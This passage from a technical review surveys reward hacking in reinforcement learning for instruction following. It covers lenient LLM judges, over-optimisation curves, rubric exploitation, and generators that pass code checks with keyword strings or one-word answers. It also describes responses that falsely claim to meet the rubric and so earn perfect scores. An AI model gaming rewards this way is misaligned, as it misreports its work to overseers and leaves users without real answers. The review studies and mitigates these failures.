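| 50% | 90 | 450 | 1 in 6 | 70% |

On a balanced test, with equal numbers of satisfying and violating notices, the judges in the top two rows would score only nine points apart. Yet here one mostly rewards compliance and the other mostly rewards violations, because violating notices outnumber satisfying ones by nine to one. If half of the notices satisfied the constraint, about 82% of those accepted at a 20% false-pass rate would satisfy it. A lenient judge therefore does the most harm on constraints that the generator rarely meets.

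Now suppose the false-pass rate is 2% on constraint types from the judge's training and 20% on unseen ones, and the generator writes 1,000 notices for each. The judge's average false-pass rate is only 11%, but 91% of the unearned reward (180 of the 198 wrongly passed notices) comes from unseen constraint types. These rates are invented, since nobody seems to have measured the difference between seen and unseen constraint types. Some increase is plausible, because *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that many reward models become less accurate when the domain, difficulty or format changes.

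If training made every accepted notice more likely by the same factor, the generator would end up writing only notices that the reward model accepts. At a 20% false-pass rate, a third of them would satisfy the constraint, up from 10% originally, while the average reward would have risen from 0.27 to 1. The real outcome can be worse if the wrongly accepted notices share a feature that is easy to learn, like the closing line "This notice meets all requirements" in the earlier example.

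### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a generator optimises an imperfect one. As in Razin and colleagues' experiments, an existing reward model supplied the true or "gold" reward. This one had 6 billion parameters, and it also labelled the preference data used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. Gao and colleagues then optimised the generator against a proxy and tracked both scores.

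They measured how far the generator had moved by its KL divergence from the original. This is the average, over the new generator's responses, of the log of how much more probable each response has become. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors erode the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

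For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 16 responses gives a d of only 1.35. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would be at about n = 1,400. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the generator the previous update produced.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Penalising the generator for KL divergence had a similar effect to stopping training early, and did not increase the gold reward reached at a given KL distance.

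Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes of the gap between proxy and gold reward. Independent random noise makes the gain in gold reward smaller, much as a judge's random errors do, but it can't explain why gold reward falls. They attribute the fall mainly to the generator producing responses outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. With an unseen constraint, the generator's responses may be outside that range before training begins.

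*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence brings no further benefit. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the formula fitted well, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. By this formula, more data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

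A fuller version of the formula replaces M with pM, where p loosely represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The theory implies that if p were ten times lower for unseen constraints, the effect would be the same as losing 90% of the data, but the experiments focus on M.

The rise and fall also occurs with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one request, and the reward is usually the weighted share that a judge marks as met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They regularly had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to separate test prompts. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell 22 points from its peak. A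 constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two scores, but not why they moved in opposite directions.

### Training with a weak and a strong judge

The most detailed study of this problem is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

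Their main measure is the exploitation rate. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as met since the previous checkpoint, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. If the judge had begun to mark 20 equally weighted criteria as met and all three panel members rejected eight of them, the rate would be 40%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
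|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after medical training (0.214 before) | Peak 0.293, end 0.277 | Peak 0.319, end 0.316 |

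Agreement of 83% on the original model's responses did little to predict that most of the newly credited criteria would eventually be credited wrongly. The kinds of error also suggest that training favours responses that the judge wrongly passes. Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were wrong passes and 6.8% were wrong failures, judged against the panel. By the end of Yang and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini was passing around 40% of medical criteria that the stronger judge rejected, and the reverse error never exceeded 3.1%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test prompts and reference judges.

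Some of the rise in the exploitation rate could occur without any exploitation, because random changes in verdicts make up more of the newly credited criteria as real improvement slows. But scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, also declined under the weak judge, so the problem wasn't confined to this measure. The weak judge was still useful for a while, since the panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase in exploitation.

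The strong judge's remaining errors are harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on other data, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members all had F1 scores of around 80 out of 100. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. Each configuration also had only one training run.

### The judge's recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the error. The examples below apply their categories to the harbour notice.

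| Error | Share | Constraint | What the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several required parts is missing | 32.9% | Say when boats must leave and where they can moor | Only the departure time |
| The list is too short | about 3% | Give three ways to contact the office | Two ways |
| The judge infers an unstated claim | 17.9% | Say that fuel sales will stop | "The harbour will close" |
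| A supporting reason or detail is missing | 16.6% | Advise leaving early, with a reason | The advice alone |
| A related item replaces the required one | about 8% | Give the harbour master's number | The office's number |
| The text only matches the topic | 21.1% | State the speed limit near the dredger | "Take care near the dredger" |

The third and fourth rows make up the category Mahmoud and colleagues call "treating implicit content as explicit". A sympathetic reader might make the same inference, and it is often reasonable when judging general helpfulness, but it is a mistake when the user asked for an explicit statement.

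The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the patterns are basic limitations of rubric checking. They may be right, but the same two language models described and sorted the errors from every run. This could have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

### What a strong judge leaves open

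A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric omits something important. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's response for 78.4%.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses nearly tripled in length. Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by more than twice as much, so a better judge reduced the loss in quality but did not prevent it.

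One possible explanation is that adding material was the easier way to earn reward, and each addition could introduce an error. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while negative criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. During training, satisfaction of the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the negative criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

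This evidence is correlational, and the panel's instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the result. Under those instructions, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate response. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

User constraints are often less one-sided than these rubrics. For example, "At most 80 words" directly penalises added material. But a larger problem is that a reward based only on constraints doesn't measure whether the response does the task. "The harbour will close. Owners should avoid the harbour." is short and formal and uses the keyword twice, so it earns full marks without giving a date.

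### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap. The generator, which normally doesn't receive the rubric, writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable those responses are with and without it:

gap = average of [ℓ(o | request) − ℓ(o | request and rubric)]

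Here o is a response and ℓ is its average log probability per token. If ℓ is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the generator already writes much as it would with the rubric. When the gap stops shrinking, training may have stopped improving the generator.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had peaked, but stopping at the gap's peak would have helped only slightly. Across three sizes of generator, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's score, while choosing the one with the largest gap lost at most 0.13%.

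The signal also depends on hiding the criteria from the generator. A user's constraints are already in the request, so a rubric that only repeats them should barely change the generator's probabilities, and the gap would start near zero. The signal might still help when the rubric adds criteria that the user didn't state.

### Four causes

The failures have four main causes, which call for different responses. A better judge removes some of them but not others.

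| Cause | Example on the harbour notice | Would a more accurate judge fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | The judge treats any notice that opens "Dear Sir or Madam" as formal, however chatty the rest is | Yes |
| Mention alone | A 95-word notice describes itself as under 80 words, and the judge believes it | Yes |
| Partial credit | A notice breaks the word limit but makes up the lost marks by including more of the requested details | Only if the judge is passing half-met constraints |
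| Omitted quality | The notice meets every constraint but gives no dates | No |

The best evidence on surface cues in constraint training comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, the dataset behind VerIF, and added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen cue. They also recorded the reward without the bonus, so they could tell when the generator began to exploit the cue.

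| Cue that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Score on Pyatkin's IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| A particular layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |

The untrained model scored 31.7, so training with any of these bonuses made it worse at following unfamiliar constraints. The generator did not exploit a fourth cue, phrases of blessing, on this dataset, probably because it rarely wrote such phrases.

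The generator exploited a cue sooner if the cue tended to appear in good responses early in training. Particular words were slightly more common in successful responses, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful ones. The generator exploited the cues in the same order on a medical dataset, although there were only six runs in total. If the pattern is general, the cues most likely to cause problems early are those that look most like signs of quality. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a real judge's biases would do.

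A generator can also earn large rewards for responses that claim to meet the criteria but lack the content to do so. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first trained one generator to imitate responses that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it on science questions with rubric rewards. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. One response claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric, and it received a perfect score.

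When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with an instruction not to credit such claims, the generator's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently detect much of the problem but hadn't been instructed to check for it. A generator with a different first stage of training had only 1.7% of its responses flagged, so the behaviour may have depended partly on what the first generator learned before reinforcement learning. For a word limit, a code checker would ignore the claim and count the words, though code checkers also have gaps that a generator can exploit.

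Partial credit can favour the worse response even when every verdict is correct. Suppose the port authority sets an 80-word limit and lists five details to mention. A 95-word notice with all five details earns 5/6, while a 78-word notice with three earns 4/6. Training would favour the longer notice even if the limit were strict and the details only desirable.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this effect on medical questions with Qwen3-4B. Training on a weighted sum of criteria raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response got the important decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The incentive was present before training, when naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

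The researchers then changed how the reward combined the criteria without rewording them. Giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovered about a third of the loss. Cutting the responses' length by 42% recovered almost none of it.

The paper presents this as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important failures, but the two are compatible. Regrouping recovered only about a third of the loss, and it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. Results also varied by subject, with regrouping recovering little in science. In creative and other writing tasks, the same summed reward improved the held-out score by 16 points, and the researchers could not explain why.

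## Do exact code checks avoid the problem?

A code checker makes almost no mistakes about the constraint it was written to check, so its reward gap t − f is close to the maximum of 1. If judge errors were the only reason generators exploit rewards, training with code checkers should do no harm.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained generators in this way, using a method they called IF-RLVR, for instruction-following reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They took requests from a public training set, added up to six constraints to each, and used code checkers to compute the reward for GRPO. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 templates and the 29 new training templates, called IFTrain. To build the IFBench test, they added the 58 test constraints to real user requests, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

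### How far the generator's skill carries over

The main starting model was Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that had already been trained on preference pairs. The table shows its accuracy on each test, and on some categories within each, before and after IF-RLVR.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (templates used in training) | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| – length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
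| – keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFBench (new templates) | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| – counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| – format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| – sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| – words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

The generator clearly improved on constraints it had never been rewarded for following, though it still failed more than half of them. However, the published lists of training and test templates share one constraint almost word for word, which requires a keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence. It belongs to the "words" category, where the gain was largest. Four of the other 12 test templates in that category closely resemble training templates. For example, one requires ten palindromes, where a training template requires one. Much of the gain may therefore come from constraints similar to those used in training.

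Pyatkin and colleagues also varied what was new:

- To vary the mix of familiar and new types, they trained on the 29 IFTrain templates plus 5 to 25 of the IFEval ones. Accuracy on IFEval was highest with all 25. Accuracy on IFBench depended much less on how many they included.
- When the training values did not overlap with the test values, accuracy on IFEval was consistently lower than when the ranges matched. A wider range that included the test values worked as well as the matching range, and often better.
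- Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints lowered IFEval accuracy the most. Leaving out changes of case or format constraints made little difference, and accuracy stayed at about 90%.

The starting model already scored 82.9% on case and 94.2% on format, so it had less to learn there than on length. This is a simpler explanation for the last result than skill at case and format carrying over from other categories, though that is also possible. The published scores also cover all of IFEval, including the categories kept in training, which hides part of any loss on the category left out.

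Training on requests with up to five or six constraints also gave better results than training on requests with up to three, although no IFBench prompt has more than two.

High accuracy on familiar constraints did not guarantee high accuracy on new ones. In a separate comparison of training methods, the same starting model trained with GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval but only 30.6% on IFBench. The final version scored less than three points higher on IFEval but 14 points higher on IFBench.

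All of this evidence concerns generators, not reward models, because a programmer wrote a new checking function for each of the 58 test constraints. The equivalent experiment for reward models would involve training one on responses to the 29 IFTrain templates and testing it on response pairs for the 58 test constraints. The "Precise IF" part of RewardBench 2 could supply some of those pairs.

### Passing the check without answering

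The generator's responses became worse in other ways after training. Tülu 3 8B DPO's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses to ordinary requests. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so it had not lost its general abilities.

In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the question is how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, several highlighted sections and certain keywords, including "interview" and "shoulder". The response just repeats the keywords in bold and never mentions a price.

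Goldstein and colleagues found the opposite extreme when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the IFTrain data. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0 in 180 steps, while its median response to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and 38% of responses earned a high reward with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of alternate history about China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model responded with the single word "China" and received full marks.

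The two failures probably differ because the constraints differ. Almost any very short text satisfies a ban or an upper limit, but it needs padding to reach a minimum length. In both cases, the generator found an easy way to pass without answering the request.

Leading models sometimes do this as well. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used IFBench to measure constraint satisfaction (the share of prompts that pass the code checks) and response quality (how well the response answers the underlying request). Quality is the average of scores from 1 to 10 given by three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33. When the request also demanded exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

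Among the tested models, higher constraint satisfaction tended to go with lower quality, which makes the public rankings harder to interpret. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) reported 82.9% on IFBench for Grok 4.20 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models, even though Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of a broader index of ability. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is now 83.3%, for Grok 4.3. Ai2 attributes the mismatch between the two rankings to developers putting less training effort into instruction-following than into coding and tool use. Another possibility is that some models break a constraint to preserve the quality of the answer, which the pass rate counts as a failure.

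Some loss of quality is unavoidable. IFBench includes a constraint that each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet, and nobody could explain dredging well under that rule. The average drop in quality therefore overstates how much models exploit the check.

Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of checkpoints from OLMo 3, a family of open models from Ai2. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the models first on example responses, then on preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the one before it. The reinforcement learning stage also covered mathematics, code and general chat, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

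### Adding a preference reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore quality by adding a general preference reward model to the checker. Let V be the checker's reward and S the preference model's score. The final reward F is:

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 was roughly the preference model's average score. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on training reasoning models, describes the same problem. Its developers found that a checker alone made responses less appealing to people, since a badly written summary could earn full marks for being under 300 words. The rule in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is stricter:

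- 1 + σ(S′) if the response passes the check
- 0 if it doesn't

S′ is the preference score after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows results for both rules, with general quality in the last column. That column gives AlpacaEval 2 scores for Tülu and scores on ArenaHard, another chat benchmark, for the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model, so it is comparable only within each model.

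| Model and reward | IFEval | IFBench | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO, before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| – checker only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| – checker plus preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Nemotron 8B, before reinforcement learning | 66.3 | 23.2 | 71.7 |
| – after preference model only | 45.5 | 23.9 | 89.9 |
| – after a further stage with both | 83.3 | 42.1 | 86.3 |

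Pyatkin and colleagues describe the combined version of Tülu as "slightly lower" on instruction following, which understates the drop. That version recovered about 84% of the lost AlpacaEval score but kept only 24% of the gain on IFBench.

The form of the rule may be partly responsible. Suppose each constraint is worth one mark. A notice that meets two of three constraints and gets a high preference rating scores 2 + 1 = 3, while one that meets all three but gets a low rating scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The preference rating can therefore outweigh a whole constraint, and general preference models are poor at detecting violations. Under the Nemotron rule, a passing response always scores more than 1 and a failing one scores 0, so the preference rating can only decide between responses that pass.

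The Nemotron model gained 18 points on IFBench in the combined stage and lost less than four points on ArenaHard. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that Nemotron's rule is better than Tülu's, because its preference model was also larger (72 billion parameters against 8 billion) and its developers give no scores for a run with the checker alone.

The reverse failure also appears in the Nemotron results, where training on the preference model alone raised ArenaHard by 18 points but lowered IFEval by 21. The developers attribute this partly to a conflict between what the preference model rewards and what strict constraints require.

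### The term that the checker leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why an exact check isn't enough. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a response. The aim is a generator whose responses are likely under p(y | x, c), the distribution of good responses to the request and constraints together. By Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator doesn't depend on y, so the best response is the one that maximises:

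log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

A code checker supplies the first term, which measures whether the response satisfies the constraints. Its reward omits the second term, which measures how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone.

For a hard constraint, p(c | y, x) is either 1 or 0. The target distribution is therefore the ordinary distribution of answers to the request, with every violating response removed and the rest scaled up to total 1. Suppose that, without constraints, 20% of a model's responses are proper notices that happen to comply, 0.001% are compliant strings such as "Harbour harbour", and the rest violate a constraint. Proper notices then make up 99.995% of the target distribution. The checker gives both kinds of compliant response a reward of 1, so the reward does nothing to keep them in that proportion.

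The second term measures quality only if the model used to estimate it already answers requests well. Yoon and colleagues use the generator as it was before reinforcement learning, which they call the reference policy. They also replace the total log probability with the average per token:

ℓ(y) = (1 / |y|) × log π_ref(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens. Averaging over tokens matters because the total would often favour very short responses. A 100-token notice at −1.2 per token totals −120, while a one-token response at −6 totals only −6, even though the notice has the higher average. Because of this averaging, the reward that Yoon and colleagues use doesn't follow exactly from the Bayes' rule formula, though the formula motivates the method.

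### CALIF's likelihood band

The obvious next step would be to reward a high ℓ, but that creates another way to cheat, since repetitive text is very predictable. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), instead rewards values of ℓ within a band. Before training, the reference policy writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. Both are then scored as answers to the request alone:

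- ℓ₀ is the score of the response written with the constraints. A new response below this level may answer the request less well than the model did before training.
- ℓ₁ is the score of the response written without them. A response above this level is more predictable than the model's natural answer, which may indicate repetition.

If v is the share of constraints that a response satisfies, its reward is:

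- v if ℓ < ℓ₀
- v + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

A response inside the band that satisfies no constraint also gets 0. If ℓ₀ exceeds ℓ₁, there is no band, and responses up to ℓ₁ get v while those above it get 0.

The table applies the rule to the harbour request with only its two hard constraints, assuming that ℓ₀ is −1.6 and ℓ₁ is −0.9.

| Response | ℓ | Checker's reward | CALIF's reward |
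|---|---|---|---|
| Notice A, which meets both constraints | −1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Notice B, with "harbour" only once | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "Harbour harbour" | −6.0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The harbour will close. The harbour will close." | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If half the responses in a group are like A and half are "Harbour harbour", the checker alone gives them all an advantage of zero, while CALIF gives the responses like A +1 and the others −1. The effect is weaker when some responses fail the check. In a group with one A, one B and two keyword strings, each string still gets about +0.4, compared with +0.9 for A. CALIF therefore doesn't penalise empty responses directly, and works only if the generator also writes better ones that pass.

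The method needs no judge or extra reward model, because training usually keeps a copy of the reference policy anyway. It adds at most one pass through that copy for each response.

### Results

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. The data was a set of 95,373 prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues had released, with one to five constraints each. Averaged over the five generators, the results on IFBench were:

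| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checker only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level but achieved less than half of the checker's gain in constraint satisfaction. Part of the checker's gain came from responses that hardly answered the request, so not all of the difference is a real loss.

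The clearest evidence of avoidable damage comes from prompts where the generator passed the check both before and after training. Quality on these prompts fell by 1.26 points after training with the checker alone and did not change after training with CALIF. One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The original model passed with a reasonable explanation that scored 7. The checker-trained model also passed, but its entire answer was the word "config", which scored 1. The original model could already follow the constraint and answer well, so the constraint can't explain the drop in quality.

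On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checker alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. This comparison is less reliable because CALIF produced fewer passes, and they may have been on easier constraints. The generators trained with the checker alone lost the most quality on constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the original models.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave these quality scores. It also rated CALIF's responses better in direct comparisons, with a win rate of 78%, counting each tie as half a win.

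Three other benchmarks, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, include criteria about content and meaning, so they test whether the gains extend beyond code-checkable constraints. In 45 comparisons between a trained generator and its original version, training with CALIF raised the score in 40 and training with the checker alone raised it in 14. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, the share of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion fell from 18.1% to 12.4% with the checker alone and rose to 19.3% with CALIF. The checker alone did better than CALIF in only four comparisons, all on ComplexBench's format constraints, which most resemble the training data.

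Yoon and colleagues also tried basing the bonus on an LLM judge's score instead of ℓ. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tülu's quality was slightly higher than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) and its constraint satisfaction slightly lower (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same prompt as the evaluation. CALIF's main benefit here is achieving a similar balance without running a second model.

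### What each part of the band does

The ablations, which remove or replace parts of the method, used Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning. Length is in tokens.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average ℓ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Checker plus a direct bonus for likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
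| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The direct bonus was 0.1 × e^ℓ for any response that satisfied at least one constraint. It raised likelihood as intended but produced the worst answers in the table, as the generator replaced its earlier shortcut with a new one: long, very repetitive text. Responses became more than three times as long, and only 18% of their two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71% before training.

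Without the lower limit, keyword strings earn the same bonus as proper answers, so the results resemble those of the checker alone. Without the upper limit, the generator drifts towards predictable text, though less than it does with the direct bonus.

Each limit comes from a single sampled response. To check whether the results depended on those samples, Yoon and colleagues sampled eight responses of each kind and tried a narrower and a wider band based on the averages. Quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04, and constraint satisfaction between 28.7% and 30.7%.

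A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy did not work as well. When the penalty was large enough to restore quality to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was 23.0%, less than one percentage point above where it began. That penalty discourages almost any change, including those needed to follow constraints.

The lower limit could also deny the bonus to good responses that satisfy a difficult constraint. If the reference policy ignores the constraint, its response is an ordinary answer with a high ℓ₀. A response that satisfies "every third word must be in French" would be unlikely as an answer to the request alone, so it would fall below ℓ₀ and miss the bonus even if it were excellent. This may partly explain CALIF's lower constraint satisfaction. Likelihood also can't reliably detect false statements, since an invented phone number can be as probable as the real one.

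### Rewarding the task as well

Exact checking removes errors about the stated constraint, but it doesn't reward the rest of the request, including any soft constraints.

Goldstein and colleagues also reward the model for doing the task. Each request in their training set, LIFT-Train, asks for a document. An LLM judge checks whether the required content is present, and code checks the hard constraints. Qwen2.5-7B's median response stayed above 380 words, and none of its high-scoring responses had fewer than 30. Its AdvancedIF score rose by 0.9 points, whereas training on IFTrain had lowered it by 1.8, though both changes are small. Its IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 16 for IFTrain. LIFT-Train leaves out IFBench-style constraints, so the result is weak evidence about whether a generator can learn difficult hard constraints and still answer well.

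*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, is more informative on that point. One stage combined 14,000 single requests with 13,000 conversations. Code could check the constraints in the single requests, and in the conversations an LLM judge assessed whatever code couldn't check. A response earned a reward only if it met every requirement. The model's IFBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.8 and its AdvancedIF score from 45.5 to 62.9.

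The model's responses also became shorter, so a fall in length isn't proof of reward hacking. The developers attribute the shorter responses to rewarding only what a response must do. When they added about ten criteria per request for optional content, the model began writing long, repetitive responses to cover as many criteria as possible.

Including requirements that need a judge brings back the judge's errors and the risk that the generator will exploit them. *Rufus-Air* uses a learned preference model only in its final stage, so that the generator has less time to find the preference model's weaknesses.

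## What makes a learned constraint reward more reliable?

Most requests mix constraints that code can check with ones that need a judge, so a practical reward usually contains some of the judge's errors. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce those errors or limit their harm to training, but hardly anyone has tested these methods separately on unseen constraint types.

### Writing a checker for each constraint

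A code checker is nearly exact, but someone has to write it. RewardAgent, which Peng and colleagues introduced alongside Peng's IFBench, has a language model write the code when the request arrives:

1. A router, which is a language model with a short description of each available check, decides which checks the request needs. One check covers factual claims and the other covers hard constraints.
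2. For hard constraints, a language model lists them and writes a Python function for each that returns 1 or 0. If a function crashes, the model receives the error message and rewrites it.
3. The system runs the functions on the response and averages the results.
4. It adds this average, and the factual score if there is one, to a score from ArmoRM, a general preference reward model.

For the harbour request, the code would give notice A a score of 1 and notice B a score of 0.5, because B misses one of the two hard constraints. B could still get the higher total if ArmoRM scored it more than 0.5 above A. Only ArmoRM would judge the formal tone, whereas VerIF, the group's later method, gives soft constraints to an LLM judge.

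The table shows accuracy on Peng's IFBench, by the number of constraints that the worse response violates.

| Reward | Three or more | Two | One | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| RewardAgent with small open models | 70.2% | 63.9% | 67.8% | 66.9% |
| ArmoRM plus a direct score from GPT-4o mini | – | – | – | 58.8% |

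The last row uses the same two models as the second, but GPT-4o mini reads and scores the response without writing code. Accuracy falls below that of ArmoRM alone, so RewardAgent's gain comes from running code rather than from adding a second model's score. The figures for the smaller groups are noisy. For example, giving the factual check a search engine, which shouldn't affect word counts, raised the two-violation figure from 69.2% to 80.5%.

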